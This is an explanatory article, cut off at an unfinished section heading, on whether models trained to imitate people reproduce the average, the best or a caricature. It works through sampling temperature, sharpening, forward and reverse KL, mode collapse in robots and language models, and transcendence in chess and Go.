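# Do Models Trained to Imitate People Copy the Average Human, the Best, or a Caricature?

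## What would it mean to copy the average, the best or a caricature?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start by learning to imitate people. Developers feed them trillions of words, mostly written by people, and adjust them until they are good at predicting what comes next. Other programs learn the same way from other records, such as amateur chess games. In imitation training, a model learns to predict or reproduce what people did, with no separate measure of whether they did it well.

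The people a model learns to imitate disagree with one another, and many of them are wrong, so it is not obvious which behaviour the model should produce. It might reproduce the whole spread of what people do, blend them into one middling person, or outperform all of them. It might also produce a caricature, which exaggerates what distinguishes a person or group beyond what human data show. It is hard to tell which of these has happened, partly because "average" has more than one meaning.

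Suppose one hundred people answer a question whose right answer is 4. Fifty say 2, thirty say 4 and twenty say 10. The mean answer is 4.2, which nobody gave.

### How prediction becomes imitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the writer's token a probability of 50 percent, 4.6 if it gave 1 percent, and infinite if it gave zero.

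A model that gives the answers 2, 4 and 10 probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent has an average penalty of 1.03 over the hundred people. Giving each answer one third raises the penalty slightly, to 1.10. Putting 98 percent on 2, the most common answer, and 1 percent on each of the others raises it to 2.31, because half of the people did not pick 2. A model that put all its probability on 4.2, the average answer, would have an infinite penalty.

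No set of probabilities beats 50/30/20 here, and in general none beats the true distribution. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states that, for language, the true distribution of next words minimizes the cross-entropy loss. This is because the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two match.

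When many people wrote the text, the "true distribution" is a mixture of theirs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write it out for k contributors who are equally likely to have answered:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that contributor i gives answer y to question x. Even if each of the hundred people gives the same answer every time, the perfect learner may answer 2 the first time it is asked and 10 the second. It reproduces the process of picking a contributor at random and asking them, rather than the behavior of any one contributor.

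The equal weights are a simplification, because in real text people who write more about a subject count for more. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. But the loss has no term for truth. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes that high probability means "typical, not correct". In the example, the perfect learner is wrong 70 percent of the time, as often as the people are. Real models only approximate the perfect learner, since their data are finite and the network may be unable to represent the true distribution.

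### Sampling, temperature and sharpening

The model outputs a list of probabilities, and some rule has to turn that list into an answer. The simplest rule is to draw an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over many draws, a faithful model gives a 50/30/20 split. For longer text, the program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Most systems let the user change the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, so 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, or about 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent after rescaling. Near zero, the program almost always gives 2, the mode, or most probable output.

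Low temperature is one form of sharpening, which means any change that makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer. In this example, sharpening reduced the right answer's share from 30 percent to 24 because the most common answer was a mistake that half the crowd shared. Suppose instead that 40 people give the right answer and the other 60 are spread evenly over twenty wrong ones, with three people on each. A faithful sampler is still wrong 60 percent of the time, but squaring the probabilities now raises the right answer's share to 90 percent. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes language models in this second situation, where the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one but still usually isn't sampled. Sharpening therefore reduces scattered errors but reinforces widely shared ones. When errors are scattered, it can even make a model outperform everyone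 it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

Temperature acts on each token in turn. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, for answers longer than one token, this differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. In an example adapted from theirs, one possible answer begins with "Probably" and has a probability of 44 percent, while two others begin with "I" and have 28 percent each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives the first answer 55 percent. Doing the same token by token gives it only 38 percent, because "I" is the more likely first word. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always starts with "I" and so almost never produces the most probable answer.

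### Three things people call average

A claim that a model "gives the average answer" could mean that it gives the mean answer (4.2), a typical sample (whatever a randomly chosen person says), or the most common answer (2). These behaviours score differently.

| Way of answering | Output | Exactly right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all answers | 4.2 every time | 0% | 0.04 |
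| Random draw from the crowd | 2, 4 or 10, at 50/30/20 | 30% | 9.2 |
| Random draw after squaring | 2, 4 or 10, at about 66/24/11 | 24% | 6.4 |
| Commonest answer | 2 every time | 0% | 4 |
| One of the thirty who were right | 4 every time | 100% | 0 |

The choice of score matters a lot. Sharpening improves the squared-error score because it suppresses the wild answer of 10, but it worsens the exact-match score. The mean does extremely well on squared error but is useless for exact matches. Most language has no mean, because answers such as "yes" and "it depends" can't be averaged. For text, "average" therefore usually has to refer to a typical sample or the most common output.

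Those two differ more as the output gets longer. Ahmed and Singh (2026) illustrate this in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. In twenty flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08 percent. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of over 53 percent. An imitator that always produced the most probable sequence would never produce tails. Similarly, ordinary writing contains a steady share of less likely words, and Ahmed and Singh note that picking the most likely token at every step often leads to repetitive and generic prose.

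### What happens after pre-training

Everything so far concerns the base model, which developers get by training on a large body of text. The chatbots people use have been through further stages, called post-training. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then on long documents. Three kinds of post-training followed.

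The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives its loss as the familiar log penalty, applied to a chosen set of example answers. SFT is therefore still imitation, but of a smaller and more select group of people. If the developer collects examples from people who all answer 4, the model shifts towards 4.

Preference tuning trains the model to give answers that raters prefer, rather than to imitate what people write. The raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these choices and uses its predictions to score answers. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which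 the Olmo team used, skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If most raters find 2 the more plausible answer, 2 can end up with far more than its original 50 percent.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can often check success, such as the correct result of a calculation. The model is rewarded for answering 4 no matter how many people said 2, and this process involves no imitation.

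Post-trained models can be very bad at producing a spread of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. The model picked them 98, 2 and 1 percent of the time. Squaring the requested probabilities and rescaling them would be a much milder distortion; getting from 50 to 98 percent takes roughly the eighth power. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, similarly found that tuned models favour 7 when told to pick a random number. These tests of randomizing on request do not by themselves show that a model misrepresents how human opinions vary, which would take a comparison with human data.

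### Telling the outcomes apart

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison in *BehaviorBench*, using means and spread. They collected human choices in economic games and answers to personality surveys, and had models predict them. They then divided the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of the people's answers, and measured the gap between the two means. In the running example, the people's answers have a standard deviation of 3.03, and a faithful sampler has a ratio of 1. Squaring the shares lowers the ratio to 0.81 and the mean from 4.2 to 3.3. A model that always answered 4.2 would match the mean but have a ratio of 0.

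For six general-purpose models, Huang and colleagues report a standard deviation between 0.53 and 0.70 times the human one, averaged over nine tasks. The ratio was 0.93 for Centaur, which its developers tuned on data from psychology experiments. All seven models were among the leaders on the benchmark, so the range may not hold for weaker models. Still, the general-purpose models resemble a group of people without its most extreme members.

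A model could match the mean and the spread by giving half its answers at 1.2 and half at 7.2, so many researchers compare the share of answers each option gets. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares these shares for 45 models on 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option an equal share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. High scores are hard to reach. On the single question about 2, 4 and 10, the squared shares would score only about 5 under the basic formula, because the human answers were already fairly evenly spread.

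Testing whether a model has copied the best requires a measure of performance, such as a right answer or a winner, and a record of who contributed. Zhang and colleagues had both because they trained chess models only on games by players below a set rating, then measured the models' own ratings. Cunningham distinguishes several things that "better than humans" might mean. A model could have a smaller error than the average person (9.2 in the example), than the averaged answer (0.04), or than the best person (0). It could also do better on every question than whoever is best at that question. The averaged answer is sometimes more accurate than the best person and sometimes less. Nobody can say who the best contributor was for a model trained on the open web, so comparisons usually use a group of recruited people or experts instead.

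A caricature exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose the hundred people form two groups of fifty. In the first, 60 percent say 2, 20 percent say 4 and 20 percent say 10; in the second, the shares are 40, 40 and 20. The groups differ by 20 points on the answer 2. A model that says 2 in 90 percent of its answers as a member of the first group and in 10 percent as a member of the second gets the direction of the difference right but makes it four times too large. Sharpening alone can cause some of this exaggeration. Squaring the shares within each group and rescaling them to total 100 percent widens the gap to 37 points.

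A model can predict a group's answers poorly because it caricatures the group or because it makes different groups too similar. Hu and colleagues asked five of the strongest models to predict the answers of real demographic groups, and all five scored lower than they did for the general population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. These scores alone don't show caricature. That requires comparing the size of the predicted gap between groups with the real one.

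The outcome also depends on the task, even for a single model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 got 95 percent of the questions from an economics olympiad right, but its predictions of human behaviour had only about half the spread seen in people. Hu and colleagues found that the top models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, these models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal share. The wording of the request also matters. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw from a 70/30 split, it gave the first option all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the split, it answered 70 and 30.

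## Which training objectives blend people together, and which pick one of them?

A language model gives each possible next token its own probability, so it can represent a crowd that splits 50/30/20 among three choices. Many programs that steer cars or move robot arms instead output a single number, such as a steering angle. Developers often train these programs with squared error, which sets the penalty to the square of the difference between the program's number and the person's.

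Suppose that half of all drivers steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A program that always steers right has a squared error of 0 against half the drivers and 4 against the other half, averaging 2. A program that drives straight ahead (0) has a squared error of 1 against every driver, which is the lowest possible average. Training to minimize squared error therefore produces a program that drives into the obstacle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe this failure in a program that imitates a racing driver.

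In general, the average squared error of a fixed guess equals the variance of the human actions plus the square of the gap between the guess and their mean. Training can't change the variance, so the guess with the lowest error is the mean. The mean of 4.2 was almost right in the question about 2, 4 and 10, but guessing the mean works badly when the good actions lie on either side of a bad one.

Minimizing squared error trains a program to predict the conditional mean, which is the average of what people did in situations where the program receives similar input. If the camera image shows that the car is already drifting left, the program can learn to go left there and right elsewhere. It blends the two only when its input doesn't distinguish those situations.

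In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks in which the demonstrators took 2, 4 or 16 different routes past obstacles. The program trained with squared error followed the average route and failed on all four tasks. It also failed on every attempt with a real surgical robot, where the demonstrations showed two ways of grasping tissue. Another program that had learned only one of the two ways succeeded 85 percent of the time.

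### How robots avoid the average

Roboticists call imitation training "behavioural cloning" and the trained program a policy. One way to avoid blends is to have the policy score actions instead of outputting one. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues trained a network that takes a camera image and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of the person's action relative to a set of alternatives. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

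On a real robot arm, this policy succeeded in 88 percent of attempts to push two blocks into two targets in any order, compared with 55 percent for squared error. But the gap was larger when the order was fixed (85 versus 35 percent), and larger still when the arm had to fit a block into a slot with a one-millimetre tolerance (83 versus 7 percent). Avoiding blends is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Florence and colleagues also point to abrupt changes of behaviour, such as switching from pushing a block to nudging it into place, which an ordinary network tends to smooth over.

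*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) learns the whole distribution in another way. During training, the researchers add random noise to a recorded sequence of human actions, and a network learns to predict the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps until a usable sequence remains. Different starting noise leads to different sequences, so the robot goes left on some attempts and right on others.

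This method also uses squared error as its penalty, so squared error doesn't always produce blended behaviour. The network averages over the noise that could have produced a given blurred sequence. As the blur shrinks, only one side remains plausible, and the average points toward that side.

The policy also has to keep to the direction it chose. If it drew each step separately, it could start left and then jerk right, so Chi and colleagues have it generate several steps at once. When pushing a T-shaped block, their policy used both sides across attempts but kept to one side within each attempt. They report an average improvement of 46.9 percent over earlier methods across 15 tasks.

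*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found that this improvement does not come from the ability to represent several distinct choices. The paper compared policies that generate actions from noise with policies trained by squared error on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The generative policies did more than 5 percent better on only a few tasks, mainly ones that require high precision.

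In another test, Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions from a generative policy and had the robot perform their average. If the policy had learned to go both left and right, averaging should have made the robot fail often, but success fell only from 97 to 95 percent on the T-shaped block and from 80 to 76 percent on hanging up a tool. They also replaced the human demonstrations with those of a program that always did the same thing in the same situation. The generative policies' lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so differences between demonstrations could explain some of the lead but not all of it.

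Their explanation is that two demonstrators almost never face exactly the same scene, so a policy trained with squared error can go left in one scene and right in a slightly different one without averaging the two. Datres and colleagues support this with an estimate of how many distinct courses of action people took in similar situations. The average was between 1.0 and 1.2 for five standard simulated benchmarks, but as high as 2.3 for the tissue-grasping task, where squared error failed completely. The two papers are compatible, because blending does happen but the usual benchmarks rarely cause it. It is still unknown whether large collections of real robot data cause it more often.

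Even a policy that can represent several choices may not reproduce them faithfully. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies suppress some of the demonstrated options. To restore the balance, it changes how noise is paired with actions during training. With this change, the robot used its two hand options equally often in two real tasks, but its success rate fell from 75 to 60 percent in one and from 100 to 90 percent in the other. *MARS Policy* (2026) is designed to vary the robot's actions only where there is a real choice, such as just before the obstacle.

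Blends are hard to eliminate because the starting noise forms one continuous cloud, while the good actions form separate clusters. Somewhere in the cloud, noise that produces a move to the left borders noise that produces a move to the right. Unless the network's output changes very sharply at that border, some noise there turns into actions between the clusters. On the two tasks with 16 routes, Datres and colleagues measured gradual transitions and success rates of 47 and 41 percent, even though the policy found at least 15 of the routes in each. On the tasks with two and four routes, the transitions were much sharper and the policy almost never failed.

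### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has two directions. Write p for the distribution of human actions and q for the model's:

Forward KL: D(p‖q) = the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over what people do

Reverse KL: D(q‖p) = the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over what the model does

Forward KL is large when people do things that the model gives almost no probability, while reverse KL is large when the model does things that people almost never do. Imitation training with the log penalty minimizes forward KL, which requires only a record of what people did. Minimizing reverse KL requires knowing how likely people would be to do whatever the model does. A record doesn't directly contain those probabilities, so developers have to estimate them or keep asking an expert.

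Squared error is a special case of the log penalty. If the model's distribution must be a Gaussian, or bell curve, of fixed width, the log penalty equals the squared distance between the curve's centre and the observed value, times a constant, plus another constant. The program that hits the obstacle was therefore trained to minimize forward KL, using a distribution that can have only one peak.

Suppose people's actions follow an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred on −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The model is a single Gaussian with adjustable mean and variance. Minimizing forward KL matches both to the data, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each group and 9 from each group's distance from the middle. Only 2.3 percent of people's actions fall between −1 and 1, compared with 25 percent of the model's.

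Minimizing reverse KL instead puts the model close to one of the two peaks, with a variance of about 1. The peak it settles on depends on where training starts. The scores of the two solutions show why the objectives disagree:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One wide curve: mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| One narrow curve: mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The narrow curve does very badly on forward KL because half of the people are about six standard deviations from its centre. On reverse KL, its loss is only about 0.69 (the natural log of 2) because it makes one group's actions about twice as likely as they should be and leaves the other group out. This is why people call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

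In a more extreme example from Ke and colleagues, an expert chooses option a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner must always choose a, always choose b, or adopt a mixture that sometimes chooses c. Suppose the mixture chooses c 80 percent of the time and a and b 10 percent each. Minimising forward KL still selects the mixture, which scores 1.6, because the other two policies each give zero probability to an option the expert uses, and the penalty for that is infinite. Minimising reverse KL selects "always a" or "always b".

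Ke and colleagues argue that a robot that can't learn every route is safer sticking to one. This is plausible for avoiding obstacles, and their small examples support it. Their larger simulations don't really test it, because the demonstrations came from a program with only one way of doing each task. The argument also doesn't carry over to opinions. A model of a divided public that learned only one side's opinions would sound like a real person but leave out half of the population.

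### When the model has room for everyone

These contrasts arise only when the model is too simple for its data. If the model can match the human distribution exactly, perfect training with either objective will make it do so. In the example of a, b and c, both objectives would select a fourth policy that picks a and b half the time each, if it were available.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation. A single Gaussian fitted to a target with several peaks spread out under forward KL and settled on one peak under reverse KL. A model with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome came close to the whole target under both.

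Language models are much more like the flexible model. "Left" and "right" each have their own probability, so the model doesn't have to compromise on a token halfway between them. If no driver in the data says "straight ahead", the log penalty doesn't reward the model for making that phrase likely. A language model trained on a mixture of people therefore doesn't have to write like their average. It still might for other reasons, such as training that ended too early or too few examples.

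### What finite data do

No developer has the true distribution of human answers, only a sample of them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether fitting a model to a sample tends to make it too repetitive. They measured repetition by the collision probability, which is how often two independent answers to the same question match. For our hundred people it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, the same as for a crowd split evenly among about 2.6 answers.

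The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, where the model's outputs repeat or resemble one another more than people's do, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied. Squaring the probabilities of the answers 2, 4 and 10 and rescaling them gives a ratio of 1.32, while giving each answer a probability of one third gives 0.88.

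Suppose a developer trains many models, each on a fresh sample. Skobelev and colleagues show that their average ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

Here C(p) is people's collision probability. The variance measures how much the probabilities differ from one model to the next. The bias for each answer is the average model's probability minus the true one, and squared bias is the sum of the squares of these differences. The alignment is twice the sum of each difference multiplied by that answer's true probability. Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they can only raise the ratio. Alignment raises it if the average model overrates the common answers and lowers it if the average model underrates them.

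Two simple learners illustrate the formula. The first copies the shares of answers in a random sample of ten people. It is right on average, so its bias and alignment are zero, but any one sample is likely to be lopsided. Its variance is (1 − 0.38)/10, or 0.062, which gives an average ratio of 1.16. The second learner ignores the data and always gives each answer one third. Its variance is zero, its squared bias is 0.047 and its alignment is −0.093, so its ratio is 0.88. An imitator with too little data can therefore have a ratio above or below 1.

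With enough data, the error has to shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL, so a model whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible must have about the right variety. In the case of equal thirds, the forward KL is 0.07, which limits the gap to 0.26. The actual gap is 0.05.

The guarantee is much weaker for long answers, because the KL adds up over the tokens. A KL of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound is the square root of that, about 1.4. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules out nothing.

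The first experiment used two artificial languages with known probabilities, in which each token depends on the previous 16. For each language, the researchers trained 100 small networks at each of 100 sample sizes. For one language, the networks started from random settings and spread probability across many tokens. Their output was too varied at the smallest sample size but too repetitive at most larger ones. For the other, the networks had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, their average ratio was about 4.5, mostly because networks trained on different small samples differed so much.

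The researchers next used three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the international World Values Survey. They described a kind of person to a model by traits such as age, sex and education, and recorded the probability it gave each listed answer. They then trained the model on real respondents' answers. The four models they tested were small (about 2 to 4 billion parameters) and had already been post-trained as assistants, although the paper calls them "base models".

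In a third experiment, the same models wrote Python programs for problems from CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming contests. Two complete programs are rarely identical, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. The table shows the median ratios before and after training on all the human data. For the three surveys, it gives the range.

| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Code, before | Code, after |
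|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Three of the four models began with far too little variety on the surveys, with collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On code, the two Qwen models were too varied and the two Gemma models too repetitive. How repetitive a model is therefore depends on the task. Gemma 2, for example, had more than twice the human collision rate on the surveys but almost exactly the human rate on code. Training on human data brought the models' collision rates on code closer to the human rate, raising those that were too low and lowering those that were too high.

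Training on a small sample could push the ratio away from 1. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose from near 1 to 2.22 after such training, then moved back toward 1 as the sample grew. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model gives each answer as often as people do. A model that said 2 in 20 percent of cases and 10 in 50 percent would still have a ratio of 1 if people did the reverse. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the model's probability would have to move to a different answer to match people's answers. For the typical question and group, training on all the data reduced this share from between 32 and 76 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. When they compared the model with respondents excluded entirely from training,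 the share was still 19 to 28 percent. Some of that is noise, since these comparisons used as few as five people.

The survey result is strong evidence that ordinary imitation can teach a model how a population's answers vary. It is weaker evidence about new questions, because the researchers kept some people out of the training data but no questions. The code result is less secure because it counts only programs that Python could parse, which made up 13.5 percent of the larger Qwen model's output before training. The two Qwen models also ran with different default settings, one of them with extended reasoning switched on.

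### What imitation alone forces

A model trained to imitate people has to blend them when it must give a single answer, can't tell the relevant situations apart, and is penalized by squared error. A language model isn't restricted this way. Its objective doesn't require it to imitate the average person or give the most common answer, and with enough data moves it towards the variety found among the people who supplied the examples. In the code experiment, the examples came only from people whose programs had passed the contest's tests.

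Skobelev and colleagues distinguish two reasons a trained language model may be much less varied than people. The model may fit its training objective imperfectly, or the objective's ideal solution may itself differ from human behaviour. More human examples can reduce the fitting error, but they won't necessarily remove the second difference, which arises when developers stop training for imitation alone and start rewarding the answers that raters prefer.

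## Can an imitator outperform everyone it learned from?

An imitator can do better than the people it copies even if nobody ever rewards it for good answers. Zhang and colleagues, who call this transcendence, define it with a reward r(x, y) that scores answer y to question x. They use the reward only to measure performance and leave it out of training. If R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions, a trained model f̂ transcends its k contributors when

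R(f̂) > the largest of R(f₁), …, R(f_k)

The standard is the best single contributor over the whole test, not the best one on each question.

### Why faithful copying is not enough

A perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 can't transcend its sources if each of them is equally likely to have answered any given question. Zhang and colleagues prove this in one line. The imitator's distribution is the average of the contributors' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

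R(f̂) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)]

An average can't exceed its largest member. If three people score 30, 40 and 50 percent, the imitator scores 40.

Lowering the temperature changes the result. Near zero, the model gives the answer with the highest total probability across all contributors, which is the answer that would win if they voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when that answer scores higher, on average, than the best contributor.

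Suppose that on every question each person has a 40 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 15 percent chance of giving each of four wrong ones. Each person scores about 40 percent, and so does a model that imitates them faithfully. At a temperature near zero, however, the model picks the most likely answer, which is always the right one. It would outperform the people it learned from even if it had learned from only one such person, because it would leave out that person's random mistakes.

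A popular misconception has the opposite effect, as in the question about 2, 4 and 10. Suppose each person has a 50 percent chance of repeating the misconception, a 40 percent chance of being right and a 10 percent chance of saying something else. A faithful imitator still scores 40 percent, but at a temperature near zero the model is always wrong.

The result also depends on who makes the mistakes. If forty people out of a hundred are always right and the other sixty always pick one of the four wrong answers at random, the split would still be 40 percent for the right answer and about 15 percent for each wrong one. The most common answer would still be right every time, but the model would only tie with those forty people.

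### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion online chess games from 2023 and trained separate 50-million-parameter models, named ChessFormer, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game only as a string of characters, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had measured these levels at ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

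At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95 percent of the points against one rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model outperformed the players it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them at any temperature.

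To see where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish judge the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the best three | Chose one of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

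Even at the lowest temperature, the model found the best move less than a third of the time. The chance of winning rose by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position, but the gains varied widely. Some positions gained over 5 points, probably those where a weak player might blunder. Avoiding a few blunders in a game of about 38 moves can change the result.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The moves of players rated up to 1000 varied most, and those of players rated up to 1500 varied least.

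This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. There are only three datasets, and positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endings. Varied moves also don't guarantee that a vote will choose well, because the most popular move can still be a blunder. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the answers. A network this small, playing without a board, might also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whoever it learns from.

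Earlier models also show this effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained on games by players near a single rating between 1100 and 1900. Each network plays above the level it learned from. The researchers compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, which supplied the games, this version was rated 1582 in a slow game and 1434 in a fast one.

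### Outside chess

A similar gap appears in the board game Go. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested a network trained on a large collection of human games in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*. The user tells the network which rank to imitate, and it gives a probability for each move. Hsueh and Ikeda had it play 200 games against each of three Go programs of known strength, set each time to its opponent's rank.

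| Opponent's approximate rank | Wins when playing the likeliest move | Wins when sampling faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu (weakest) | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan (strongest) | 96.0% | 24.5% |

If the network played at the rank it was imitating, it would win about half of its games. Playing the most likely move made it far stronger than that, which Hsueh and Ikeda also explain as a majority vote. The network had learned from much stronger players too, including professionals, so this isn't transcendence in the strict sense. But it shows that a model can easily outperform the people it is supposed to imitate.

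When the network chose moves in proportion to its predicted probabilities, it played below its rank. Hsueh and Ikeda point out that it may have learned the probabilities imperfectly and that a single terrible move can lose a game. People make terrible moves too, so the network presumably makes them more often or at worse moments. Very mild sharpening fixed the problem. The researchers first adjusted the network to play closer to the opponent's last move, as people do, and raised its probabilities to a power of 1.2 against the weakest and strongest programs and 1.05 against the other. It then won between 48 and 51 percent of its games.

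Direct evidence is more limited for language. Zhang and colleagues gave several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their answers. But they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the test doesn't show that the models outperformed them.

Low temperature also approximates a vote less closely when answers are long, because the program picks each token separately. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a model has to work out a list of hidden binary numbers in steps. Always taking the most likely next step can trap the model in a loop, while a vote among complete attempts usually finds the answer. With ten hidden numbers, the paper's bounds show that always taking the most likely step succeeds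 at most 20 percent of the time, while the vote succeeds at least 99.8 percent of the time.

### Learning from specialists

The proof that a faithful copy can't outperform the people it learned from doesn't apply when they write more about some subjects than others. This gives an imitator another way to outperform them, which *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls skill selection. The paper calls the removal of random errors skill denoising.

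If a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's, both score 60 percent on a test split evenly between law and medicine. If each wrote 80 percent of the text in their own field, a faithful imitator scores 78 percent without any sharpening. If they wrote equally about both fields, it scores 60 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text in the other's field, it scores 42 percent.

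For two contributors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence by a faithful imitator requires

average of [rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] · [gₐ(x) − g_b(x)] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is how well a answers question x, and gₐ(x) is the chance that an answer to x in the training data came from a. The condition means that people have to write more where they are better. It is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. If one person is always right and writes 90 percent of the text, and the other is always wrong, the condition holds, but the imitator scores 90 percent while the better person scores 100.

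The condition sometimes fails in real text. Cunningham notes that the people who talk most about conspiracy theories or pseudoscience may be the least accurate. In 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about Virgos with a matter-of-fact list of traits, much as an astrologer would.

### A test with simulated experts

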